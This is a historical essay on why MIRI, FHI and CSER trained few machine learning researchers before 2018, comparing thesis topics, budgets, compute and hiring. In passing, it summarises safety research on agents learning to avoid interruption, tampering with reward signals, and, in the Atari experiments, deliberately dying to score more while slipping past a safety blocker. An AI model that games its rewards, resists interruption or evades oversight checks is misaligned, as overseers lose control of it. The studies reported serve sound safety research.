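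A small example in the paper shows why good teaching can differ from good performance. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the human does slightly better at first by making two staples. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.1 on the second. Over both turns, one of each leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is, two staples to 92(1 − θ) and two paperclips to 92θ. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human who considered only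 the immediate reward would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that one can find the best joint strategy by solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard planning problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state of the world. Later researchers could therefore try existing algorithms for solving these problems.

They then ran an experiment in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. Afterwards the robot started from a random place and had to act on what it had inferred. In one condition the human collected as much reward as possible. In the other, the human chose a route that also taught the robot where the valuable areas were. They tested both conditions on 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences and measured regret, the reward that the robot lost because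 its estimate of θ was wrong. The instructive routes led to lower regret and did better on two other measures, whether the reward had three features or ten. An examiner could have asked for the code and repeated the test, although a small grid and a simulated human are much simpler than the conditions a household robot would face.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared at NIPS in 2016 and left others obvious improvements to make, of a size that suits a doctoral student. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) added models from cognitive science of how people teach and how learners interpret them. The original reduction to a planning problem required a lot of computation, because the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik,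 Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this exponential growth and the need to assume that the human is perfectly rational.

| Requirement | Logical induction | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A question examiners recognised | Familiar in logic and philosophy since at least 1950, but not in most of ML | An extension of a problem ML researchers had studied since about 2000 |
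| Results within months | Hard to predict | A small example, a proof and a simulation were enough for one paper |
| A standard of comparison | A list of 17 desirable properties, of which the algorithm has 12 | Regret, compared with ordinary expert demonstrations |
| Papers at ML conferences | A technical report of over 120 pages, then a short version at a conference on rationality and knowledge | A NIPS paper and several follow-ups |

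Timing is perhaps the least obvious difference. In 2015 Soares named five large open problems, including logical uncertainty, and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Scott Garrabrant found logical induction in about a year. According to MIRI, the idea came to him on his walk to work. An institute can pay a researcher to wait for such an idea, but a student with three or four years of funding takes a considerable risk by waiting.

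The standard of comparison is harder to judge. Garrabrant and colleagues collected the 17 properties from decades of earlier work, and they could show that no computable method has all of them. These properties are a real standard, but they do not rank methods as a shared test does, and critics can dispute which ones matter.

Logical induction could also have reached more readers in ML if MIRI had put more effort into papers. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the short version of the *Logical Induction* paper, explains the market idea in ordinary academic form. But in October 2016 Soares thought MIRI had spent too much time that year writing up results and proposals, and he gave the *Logical Induction* paper as an example. A supervisor would probably have told a student to spend more time on writing up.

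### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI also tried to work on problems closer to ML. Around March 2016 Taylor concluded that safety researchers should think more about learning systems, and about the same time some of her colleagues came to expect advanced AI sooner. She discussed possible problems with Yudkowsky, Soares, Paul Christiano and others. Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch then published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which asks how people could safely use learning systems much more capable than those of the time. It lists eight problems:

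- Inductive ambiguity identification: how a system can notice that its training data leave a question open, and ask a person.
- Robust human imitation: how to train a system to do a task the way a competent person would.
- Informed oversight: how people can judge the work of a system that knows more than they do about how it produced that work.
- Generalizable environmental goals: how to give a system a goal in the outside world rather than in its own sensor readings.
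- Conservative concepts: how to make a system stay close to typical examples of what people asked for.
- Impact measures: how to discourage large side effects.
- Mild optimization: how to get a system to do a task well enough without pushing it to extremes.
- Averting instrumental incentives: how to remove a system's reasons to deceive its operators or resist being switched off.

Several of these problems closely resembled existing problems in ML. Ambiguity identification, for example, is similar to active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. A student could have implemented an existing method, found a case where it fails and tried to fix it.

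For a time MIRI seemed committed to the new agenda. In October 2016 Soares said MIRI was dividing its research time between the old and new agendas, with Taylor leading the new one. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, hoped that the next hires after Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász would work on ML.

Little came of the agenda. Taylor worked on ambiguity identification with Ryan Carey, another MIRI researcher, but later thought their approach had probably been a dead end. In 2017 she explained why she had stopped working on the agenda. She was officially in charge of it but had spent most of her time on other things, including logical induction, and she thought this had been the right decision overall.

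Her main explanation was that the problems were very hard. The researchers had picked them because they seemed important and possibly solvable, whereas there was a strong intuition that the better problems in Agent Foundations had solutions. She also preferred theory to experiments, and theory alone was not enough for these problems. For environmental goals, for instance, it was unclear what mathematical statement would count as a solution.

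Taylor's account closely matches the requirements of a thesis. The eight problems were recognisable enough, but MIRI's approach to them lacked a standard of comparison and a method that gave early results. Experiments might have supplied both, but researchers would have had to study much smaller versions of the problems. Taylor doubted that this was the right trade-off. She had come to think that the central problems of AI safety were philosophically confused and that researchers could not simply formalise them. She had also turned against shaping research so that outsiders could understand it. If she was right, a good thesis topic might still have been poor safety research.

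By 2018 MIRI's researchers returned to the ML agenda only occasionally. MIRI continued Agent Foundations alongside a new programme it had begun in 2017. In November 2018 Nate Soares (2018) wrote that this programme involved building software to test ideas, much of it in Haskell. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly making small corrections to reduce their errors. Soares thought that most outsiders would consider the work "of academic interest but of no practical interest".

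MIRI also planned to keep the technical details of its research private, which ruled out an ordinary thesis on any topic. A university may delay the publication of a thesis, but examiners from outside the institute have to read it before the university can award a doctorate, and the student needs published papers to get a job.

### Few advocates among AI researchers

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of Agent Foundations. He considered MIRI's people thoughtful and dedicated, but had more doubts about the research, which had won fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than he would have expected of a very promising approach. His evidence included the unfavourable 2016 reviews, but he gave more weight to long conversations with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

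Dewey accepted that MIRI's position outside universities and its unusual way of writing explained some of researchers' lack of interest. He saw a possible parallel in philosophical decision theory, where he believed MIRI had made an important advance that few professional philosophers had taken up. But a few philosophers who had seriously studied that work thought well of it, and he knew of no comparable support for Agent Foundations in AI. Researchers had also responded well to other subjects that MIRI had promoted. At CHAI, Russell and his students were publishing on how to specify human values and on corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

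Dewey also knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He gave the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learning agent, although two accomplished ML researchers had told him that it inspired their work. He thought a mature version of Agent Foundations had around a 10% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. He still favoured supporting some of this work because few others would do it.

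He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants in this area to come from increasing the number of people who understood both ML and the risks of advanced AI, and he thought Agent Foundations did much less to increase that number than other safety research did.

Soares replied publicly that basic theory often tells researchers which tools suit a problem. He thought that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. Claude Shannon's theory of information and Alan Turing's theory of computation were better examples of what he hoped for. Bayesian probability helps ML researchers justify their methods, and he thought a good theory of logical uncertainty could do the same. His reply mainly addressed whether the research would be useful and did not list supporters. The year before, Rob Bensinger of MIRI had named one, the prominent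 theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considered logical induction important and theoretically interesting. Bensinger conceded that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory.

Dewey's finding that the research had "few advocates" matters for a prospective student whether or not he was right about the research itself. But a doctorate requires only a supervisor, two sympathetic examiners and a few reviewers, and even a small number of advocates could have filled those roles. The student would have had difficulty later, when applying for jobs from people who did not see the point of the thesis.

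### FHI's and CSER's subjects

Most of FHI's research would have failed as an ML thesis because it belonged to other disciplines. Work on the ethics of enhancement or the long-term strategy of AI development could earn a doctorate in philosophy or politics. Even some of the institute's technical work on AI appeared in philosophy journals. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper in *Minds and Machines* on how to control an AI that only answers questions. The paper compares possible precautions and their weaknesses but contains no learning algorithm that an ML examiner could test.

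Four years later, Armstrong took up a related question with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which was accepted by the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). If an operator sometimes stops a learning robot to prevent an accident, the robot may treat the interruptions as a feature of its surroundings and learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong defined what it would mean for interruptions to leave the robot's learning unaffected. They proved that Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, already meets the definition, and that a similar algorithm called Sarsa meets it after a small change. Every specialist in the field knew these algorithms, so the paper had a recognisable question and a standard of comparison.

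Owain Evans's work also met the test. In 2016 he published a paper with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who were then at Stanford, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They showed how a program can infer what people want even when those people procrastinate or hold false beliefs, and compared the program's conclusions with human judgements. FHI's 2017 papers on reinforcement learning met the test too.

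So by 2016 FHI had at least two lines of research that an Oxford student could have turned into an ML thesis. But on both, an FHI researcher had worked with co-authors from a stronger technical group, which suggests that FHI could come up with the research questions but benefited from help in putting them in a form that ML reviewers would accept.

CSER's first researchers seem to have produced nothing comparable. Horizon-scanning and biotechnology governance are far from ML, and Yang Liu's work on decision theory would have suited examiners in philosophy. A CSER student's topic would have been an obstacle even if someone in Cambridge's engineering department had been willing to supervise.

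### The Australian National University

The Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra provides strong evidence that Agent Foundations was not too abstract for a doctorate. Marcus Hutter, a professor there, had proposed AIXI in 2000. The model assigns weight to every environment that a computer program could describe, with more weight on the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so in that respect it is even less practical than a logical inductor, which a computer could run in principle.

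Hutter's students nevertheless earned doctorates for work on such agents. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) examined what an idealised agent can learn in an environment it knows almost nothing about in advance. He found that AIXI can behave arbitrarily badly if it starts with the wrong assumptions about which environments are simple. He also showed that an agent eventually does about as well as possible in a very wide range of environments if it uses Thompson sampling, an established method in which the agent picks one plausible hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while. Papers from the thesis appeared at COLT and UAI.

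Part of the thesis used a tool from Agent Foundations. To learn how other agents behave, an agent must consider it possible from the start that they are as sophisticated as itself. This is difficult because each agent's model then has to include the others' models of it. Leike, Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved this problem with reflective oracles, which MIRI's researchers had developed. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it answers at random when either definite answer would produce a contradiction. UAI accepted their paper in 2016.

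Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's students, worked directly on safety. His thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), includes research on what happens when an agent receives a false reward signal, for instance because a sensor is faulty or the agent has tampered with it. Everitt and his colleagues published this work in 2017 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and he did most of the research for the thesis before 2018.

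These theses met the four requirements even though they dealt with ideal agents. Both students posed their questions within reinforcement learning, where examiners already had definitions of good performance. They could prove a limited result, publish it and move on to the next. In the acknowledgements, Leike thanked Hutter for many hours spent reading drafts, for insisting on mathematical rigour, and for the theory "without which this thesis would not have existed". Leike also spent three months at the University of Alberta as a guest of Csaba Szepesvári, a leading theorist of reinforcement learning.

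A theoretical agenda was therefore no obstacle in itself, but MIRI needed more than a professor. It had published its agenda only in 2014, whereas by 2016 Hutter had been developing his theory for more than fifteen years, and several of his former students and collaborators knew it well enough to examine a thesis on it. Even a sympathetic professor would have needed time to connect problems such as logical uncertainty with questions that ML examiners already asked, and some of those problems might have been better suited to a degree in logic, like the one Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had begun.

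A thesis on AIXI may also fall short as training for an ML researcher, since a student can write one without training a neural network. Leike's later career suggests that the gap was not very wide. Within about a year of submitting his thesis, he was publishing experiments with deep reinforcement learning, which required programmers and graphics processors as well as mathematics.

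## Money, computing power and engineers

An institute could be short of money, compute, or people able to run ML experiments, and fixing one shortage did not always fix another. A donation could pay for a graphics card within a week, but a well-funded institute might still find that no experienced ML engineer wanted to work there.

### The institutes' budgets

According to MIRI (2016), its budget rose from $950,000 in 2014 to $1.65 million in 2015. Its income in 2015 was about $1.6 million, of which only $167,000 came from grants. Donors gave the rest, so MIRI was largely free to choose how to spend it. In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy found that MIRI had $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve, more than a year's spending. MIRI still described itself as "fairly funding-constrained" late that year, after a fundraiser had brought in $589,248 towards a goal of $750,000. It wanted to grow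 from seven technical researchers to between 13 and 17, at a cost of $3 million to $4 million a year. Lack of money was slowing MIRI's growth but did not threaten its existing work.

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports income of $5.85 million for 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's. About 42% of it was cryptocurrency, whose price had soared, including $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Yet MIRI spent just under $2.1 million, less than it had planned, mainly because it had lost the researchers on its ML agenda to other projects. By the end of the year it had far more money than it could quickly use.

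FHI's grants were larger but less flexible. According to Sandberg, the Oxford Martin School gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. Amlin, an insurance company, paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on whether insurers' shared catastrophe models could endanger the whole industry. Sandberg estimates that the Martin School supplied 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016, Amlin 20% and private donors 20%. These shares do not seem to include the $1.8 million that FHI's researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a funder of AI safety research.

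FHI was short of money in the early 2010s. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) recorded an annual budget of about £700,000, which paid for nine researchers and three other staff. More than 80% of the money came from two large projects, and FHI had only about £100,000 in reserves and general funds. Around the end of 2012, it had advertised a post and found four people it wanted to hire, but it could afford only one.

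Beckstead, who worked at FHI, also asked what the institute would do with more money. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI and was helping to set up CSER, said that with about £600,000 it would hire more support staff, extend researchers' contracts and recruit in new areas such as synthetic biology, the history of science and technology, and the social study of science. With about £3 million, he said, it might evaluate risks such as nuclear war in great depth. He did not mention ML researchers or doctoral students in computing. More money in 2014 would therefore probably have made FHI larger without making it a place to learn ML.

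Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, much of the second grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy limited hiring.

CSER had hardly any money at first. By April 2014 it had received £60,000 from Jaan Tallinn, some of which it had already spent, and another £24,000. It had also been promised £50,000 a year for three years, about £20,000 a year too little to employ one postdoctoral researcher. Its application for a large European Research Council grant had failed in the final round. Its finances improved with a three-year grant for research on managing extreme technological risk, which began in October 2015. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* gives the amount as $2,744,668, or about $915,000 a year. In March 2018 the Isaac Newton Trust, which funds research at Cambridge, added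 £668,145 over five years towards salaries (*Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting*, 2018).

Lack of money is enough to explain why CSER could not train machine learning researchers before October 2015. It is a much weaker explanation for MIRI and FHI, because training a few students cost less than either of them spent in a year.

### The price of four students at Berkeley

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $1,450,016 for a four-year project on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* says that two professors, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, would each spend about a fifth of their time on it, with help from four graduate students. They planned to start with robots that misbehave because their designers have specified the wrong objective. One of Open Philanthropy's aims was to "build a pipeline for young researchers".

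If all four students stayed for the whole project, the gift paid for 16 student-years at about $90,600 each. The table compares the gift's annual cost with what the institutes had.

| | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Dragan's project | Four years from 2017 | $1.45 million | $362,500 |
| MIRI's spending | 2015 | $1.65 million | $1.65 million |
| FHI's budget | Year to April 2014 | £700,000 | £700,000 (about $1.2 million) |
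| CSER's Templeton grant | October 2015 to September 2018 | $2.74 million | $915,000 |

MIRI spent more in 2015 than the Berkeley project received for four years. An annual payment of $362,500 would have been about 22% of that spending.

The $90,600 a year per student covers the student's pay, the project's other costs and perhaps some of the professors' pay. It leaves out much of what made the project possible. Berkeley already paid Levine and Dragan for most of the year and provided their laboratories, robots and computers. Their groups had older students who could help new ones. Berkeley also selected the four students from many applicants and would award their degrees. An organisation starting from nothing would have had to pay far more than $90,600 a year to give one student the same training.

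Open Philanthropy, like MIRI, could not admit a student or appoint a supervisor, so it paid a university whose professors could do both. MIRI could have done the same on a smaller scale, and so could FHI and CSER without leaving their own universities, although FHI would have had to find funds that a donor had not reserved for another purpose. The institutes' legal position therefore explains why they could not train students by themselves, but not why they did not pay for students elsewhere.

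The three institutes could not train machine learning researchers partly because few professors were willing to work with them. When Open Philanthropy decided in 2016 to fund CHAI, it knew of no other mainstream academic of comparable seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI as Stuart Russell. Few ML professors would have accepted money for such a project in 2013. Funding a professor would also have meant giving up control, since professors decide what their research groups work on.

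Doctoral students cost less in Britain. In 2016–17 the research councils' minimum stipend was £14,296, and tuition for a British or European student was a little over £4,000. According to Beckstead's notes, the full cost of an FHI researcher was about £77,000 a year, including travel, conferences and a share of administration. That would have supported at least three doctoral students, even after college fees. Scholarships also required no new academic post, and FHI chose this option in 2018.

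### The Leverhulme money

Russell had other sources of money before CHAI opened. Open Philanthropy listed about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. This money supported his research and his students' research. FHI's researchers had won more than five times as much as Russell from the Future of Life Institute, so weaker fundraising does not explain why FHI lacked ML students.

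Russell's $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust very probably came through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced that the trust had given £10 million for a ten-year centre with branches at Oxford under Nick Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Russell. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) names the same four universities. Russell's money had the same funder and ten-year period, and was a tenth of the total, though Open Philanthropy did not say that it was Berkeley's part of this grant. The Leverhulme Trust also normally funds institutions in Britain, so a separate ten-year grant to a professor in California would have been unusual.

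Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal with colleagues at CSER. If the inference is right, CSER helped to raise money for ML research at Berkeley before it had any ML students of its own. But the amount was modest. At the rate of the Levine and Dragan project, $150,000 a year would support one or two students. The centre had also advertised its funding mainly as paying for about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities, so some of Berkeley's share may have gone to people who already had doctorates.

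This was a reasonable use of the money if the aim was good research on AI. Russell already had students, colleagues and a laboratory, whereas CSER would have had to find a supervisor first. But it shows that CSER's staff could raise more than enough money for AI research to pay for a few studentships at Cambridge.

### How much compute a student needed

Between 2012 and 2017 academics obtained some of the best-known results in deep learning with equipment that a small institute could have bought:

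- In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, worked with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton on the image-recognition network now known as AlexNet. They trained it in five to six days on two graphics cards of a kind that Nvidia sold to video gamers for about $500 each.
- In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science trained much deeper networks on a machine with four graphics cards. Each network took two to three weeks.

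In 2017, Google's researchers trained the first transformer, the design behind most later language models, on only eight graphics processors. The smaller version took 12 hours to train and the larger one took three and a half days.

Some research was already far beyond a student's means. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo used 176 graphics processors when it beat the European Go champion in 2015. The following year, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used 800 at once to search automatically for better network designs. But there were plenty of other topics a student could work on.

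Safety experiments were often smaller still. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught programs to play Atari games by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. They rented a machine with one graphics processor and 16 ordinary processors for about $700 a month. Training took about a day, so the compute for one run cost around $25. Later that year Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published a set of safety tests in which a program moves around a grid no larger than ten squares by ten.

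Research costs more than the published run, because most runs fail or serve only to find suitable settings. Researchers also have to repeat each reinforcement learning test, because the same program can do well on one attempt and badly on the next. But fifty runs at $25 each would cost only $1,250. In 2015 Nvidia sold a ready-made desktop machine with four powerful graphics cards for $15,000, less than 1% of what MIRI spent that year.

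A doctoral student who chose a sensible topic therefore rarely needed more than a few graphics processors, and a student who worked on theory might need none. If an institute had no graphics processors in 2016, the most likely reason is that nobody there was doing research that required them. This applies to the years before 2018. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

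### Salaries and engineers

Hiring experienced people was much more expensive than buying machines. The New York Times reported in 2017 that technology companies paid typical AI specialists, including new PhDs, between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and shares. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) used a lower and admittedly very loose estimate of $300,000 for the cost of a safety researcher in industry, including overheads and compute. FHI's £77,000, only part of which was pay, was worth about $128,000 in 2014, less than half of AI Impacts' estimate. In 2016 an Oxford postdoctoral researcher typically earned between £31,000 and £38,000.

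Nonprofits could pay high salaries. OpenAI, a nonprofit like MIRI, paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, but its backers were far richer than MIRI's. FHI had less freedom to raise salaries because it hired on Oxford's pay scales. A donor who wanted FHI to match DeepMind's salaries would have had to persuade the university to make exceptions.

AI Impacts reports that several important researchers moved from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI. Leike, for example, had moved from FHI to DeepMind by mid-2017. Pay was probably not the only attraction, since the companies also had more ML colleagues and more compute. These departures removed people who could have shown newcomers how to run an experiment.

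Doctoral students accept a small stipend because they expect to gain a degree and skills that employers will pay for. They also do most of the programming in a university research group, so the group trains its own engineers. An institute without students has to compete with Google to hire people who already have the skills.

Once MIRI had the money, it tried to hire engineers, particularly people with ML experience. It planned to add about ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers (MIRI, 2017), and was generally willing to pay excellent applicants "whatever salary they would need". Its first two engineers were experienced in software but had not come from ML research. Jesse Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics and had worked on the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts, and Nick Tarleton had been lead architect at a search company.

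In the summer of 2017 MIRI also ran trials in which software engineers trained to become research engineers, and it hired one of the participants. This was the closest MIRI came before 2018 to training people for practical work in ML. But the trials lasted one summer and prepared people mainly for MIRI's own new research. The researchers on its ML agenda would have been the obvious teachers, but they were moving on that year.

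## What Oxford gave FHI's researchers and what independence gave MIRI's

In 2016 someone with a degree in mathematics or computing who wanted to work on AI safety could apply to both FHI and MIRI. Neither institute would have offered them a doctorate or a professor of machine learning as a supervisor. But FHI could put them in touch with ML researchers at Oxford and DeepMind, while MIRI could hire people whom a university would have turned away.

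### The offers in 2016

FHI's main attraction for someone learning ML was contact with other researchers. FHI reports that its researchers met DeepMind's every week in 2016 and held a joint seminar every month, alternating between Oxford and London. At one seminar, Owain Evans led a discussion of the Berkeley paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. More than 25 outside speakers visited FHI that year. According to FHI's autumn update, four interns and a summer research fellow also spent time there between July and September.

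Oxford had far more people working on AI than FHI did. In *Owain Evans*, a short University of Oxford profile, Evans says Oxford is a good place for such work because it has a large and varied group of students and academics in several departments. FHI's researchers could go to these people's seminars and ask them for advice without FHI having to employ them. The university's website also publicised FHI's research. Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer* announced Stuart Armstrong's paper with Laurent Orseau shortly before they presented it.

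Junior researchers at FHI did not have to teach. In the early years, when money was short, staff felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise as proper research. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history based largely on interviews with former staff, adds that this pressure decreased over the years.

Arbital was an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many articles. Its entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists among MIRI's specialities supporting capable people from outside academia and basic research that may not soon lead to publications. This is close to MIRI's own view of itself, but its appointments fit the description. According to MIRI's staff page, Nate Soares had been a software engineer at Google and Benya Fallenstein's degree was a bachelor's in mathematics.

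FHI could hardly have offered either of them a research post. According to Sandberg, Oxford's administration made it impossible to hire anyone who was not a conventional academic, by which he meant a postdoctoral researcher from an elite university. He says this sometimes prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. Internships were easier to get because applicants did not need a doctorate.

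MIRI could also decide by itself whom to hire. But FHI was still growing in 2016, so Oxford's procedures were not yet stopping it from hiring.

| | FHI | MIRI | CSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | An Oxford affiliation but no degree; research posts normally went to people with doctorates | No degree or university affiliation; some researchers had no doctorate | A Cambridge affiliation but no degree; its 2015 call asked for a doctorate |
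| Supervision | A research fellow such as Evans, usually on one project | MIRI's own researchers, few of whom knew ML | Senior academics, mostly from fields far from ML |
| Co-authors | DeepMind staff and doctoral students at other universities | Mostly colleagues and research associates, occasionally ML researchers such as Jan Leike | No ML co-authors known among the first researchers |
| Speed of hiring | Needed the approval of the Faculty of Philosophy | MIRI's own decision | First posts advertised in March 2015, one researcher by September |
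| Security | Contracts of two or three years | Dependent on donors, with more than a year's spending in reserve in 2016 | Main grant lasted three years |
| Freedom | No teaching and little pressure to publish | No teaching and no need to publish, but mostly on MIRI's own agendas | Applicants could propose their own projects |

FHI deliberately kept its contracts short. Sandberg explains that Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI took chances on unusual people and let their contracts run out if hiring them had been a mistake. He thinks FHI offered perhaps 30% of the people it hired a chance to stay after their first contract. A junior researcher therefore had to expect to leave within three years, and would then need papers and references that other employers valued.

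### An intern from Brown University

David Abel's 2016 internship is an example of what FHI could add for someone already learning ML elsewhere. Abel was a doctoral student at Brown University, where he had published on reinforcement learning, including a paper at ICML that year with Michael Littman, a leading researcher in the field.

At FHI, Abel worked with Evans on how a person can guide a learning agent without knowing how it works inside. They wrote *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2017) with John Salvatier of AI Impacts and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Stanford. Only Evans gave Oxford as his affiliation.

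They proposed placing a program between the agent and its surroundings. The program can change what the agent observes, alter its rewards or block its actions. In one example, an agent moves around a grid, gaining 1 point if it reaches a goal and losing 200 if it steps into lava. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program keeps it where it is and gives it the penalty anyway, so it learns to avoid lava without touching it.

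Abel and his co-authors also worked out how much an adviser's mistakes matter. Suppose a person estimates the value of every action to within 1 point. If the program blocks only actions that the person rates more than 2 points below the highest-rated one, it will never block the best action, and every action it allows will be at most 4 points worse than the best. The paper states this limit for everything the agent goes on to do, but the proof covers only one action at a time, and an agent that loses a little at every step could lose more than 4 points in total.

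The first experiment used Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, with a heavy penalty for moving the paddle too fast. Over 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent's total score was about five times worse than that of an agent the program kept below the speed limit, though by the end the unprotected agent was performing almost as well. In the second experiment, a simulated taxi had to deliver a passenger on a ten-by-ten grid. Two standard algorithms learned faster when the program stopped the taxi from dropping the passenger in the wrong place. For both experiments, Abel and colleagues wrote the interventions into the program beforehand and left tests with real people for later.

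At Brown, Abel had already worked on ruling out unpromising actions, so he brought part of the method with him. FHI contributed a question about safety, some of Evans's time and some of the money. This suggests FHI could interest a trained student in safety, but it is weak evidence that FHI could have trained one. Abel finished his doctorate at Brown and later joined DeepMind.

David Krueger, who was studying ML in Montreal, had a similar arrangement as an outside consultant. With Leike, Evans and Salvatier, he studied agents that are penalized each time they check their reward.

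### Preventing accidents in Atari games

The next group of interns ran the kind of test that Abel had left for later. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), William Saunders, Girish Sastry and Neal Jean joined as interns and helped Evans with research and engineering on preventing catastrophes while agents learn. That July, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked in *Trial without Error* whether an agent could learn a task without making any catastrophic mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot guarantee this, because an agent usually has to try a bad action to learn that it is bad.

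Their method had three steps:

1. For about four and a half hours, Saunders or Sastry watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game. They blocked every catastrophic action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty.
2. They trained a neural network, which they called the blocker, to imitate these decisions.
3. The blocker took over from the person, and the agent played at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

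Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each of three games. In Pong the agent was forbidden to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was forbidden to shoot its own defensive barriers. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner the agent was not supposed to lose a life on the first level, and deaths fell from 5 to 0.1 per thousand frames.

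For comparison, Saunders and his co-authors trained other agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them. These agents never completely stopped causing them. To find out why, they took an agent that had mastered Pong under the blocker's protection and counted how often it attempted the forbidden move, which was about 12 times in every thousand games. Part of its behaviour was random, but removing the randomness raised the rate to 79. When they stopped the agent from learning further, the rate fell to 3, and with both changes it fell to zero. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden move was and had to learn it again.

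The first version of the Road Runner blocker failed. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get, so the agent could score more by dying. After 16 million frames it learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker did not stop it, probably because few of its training examples looked like this. Saunders and his co-authors spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 examples and retrained the blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

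Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human time the method needs. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each frame, one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the blocker needed about 120 examples of these, which comes to a little over four hours. But once an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempts one about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimated at least a year. They called the results mixed and said the method would not work in more complex settings without new techniques.

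This was the closest FHI came to training people in ML before 2018. The two interns adapted published code from OpenAI, which saved them a lot of engineering. They compared their method with an alternative, found the reason for a difference and fixed a failed experiment. A doctoral student in an ML group learns to do the same things, but over years and with more people to ask. The work also passed at least light outside review, since a short version appeared at a conference on autonomous agents in 2018.

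Later in 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute reported that Evans had started another project with Sastry, along with Jean, Stuhlmüller and Ryan Carey, who had worked on MIRI's ML agenda. Saunders and Sastry both went on to OpenAI, where Saunders was the lead author of a 2022 paper that was also about human oversight. It studied language models that point out flaws in a text to help people judge it.

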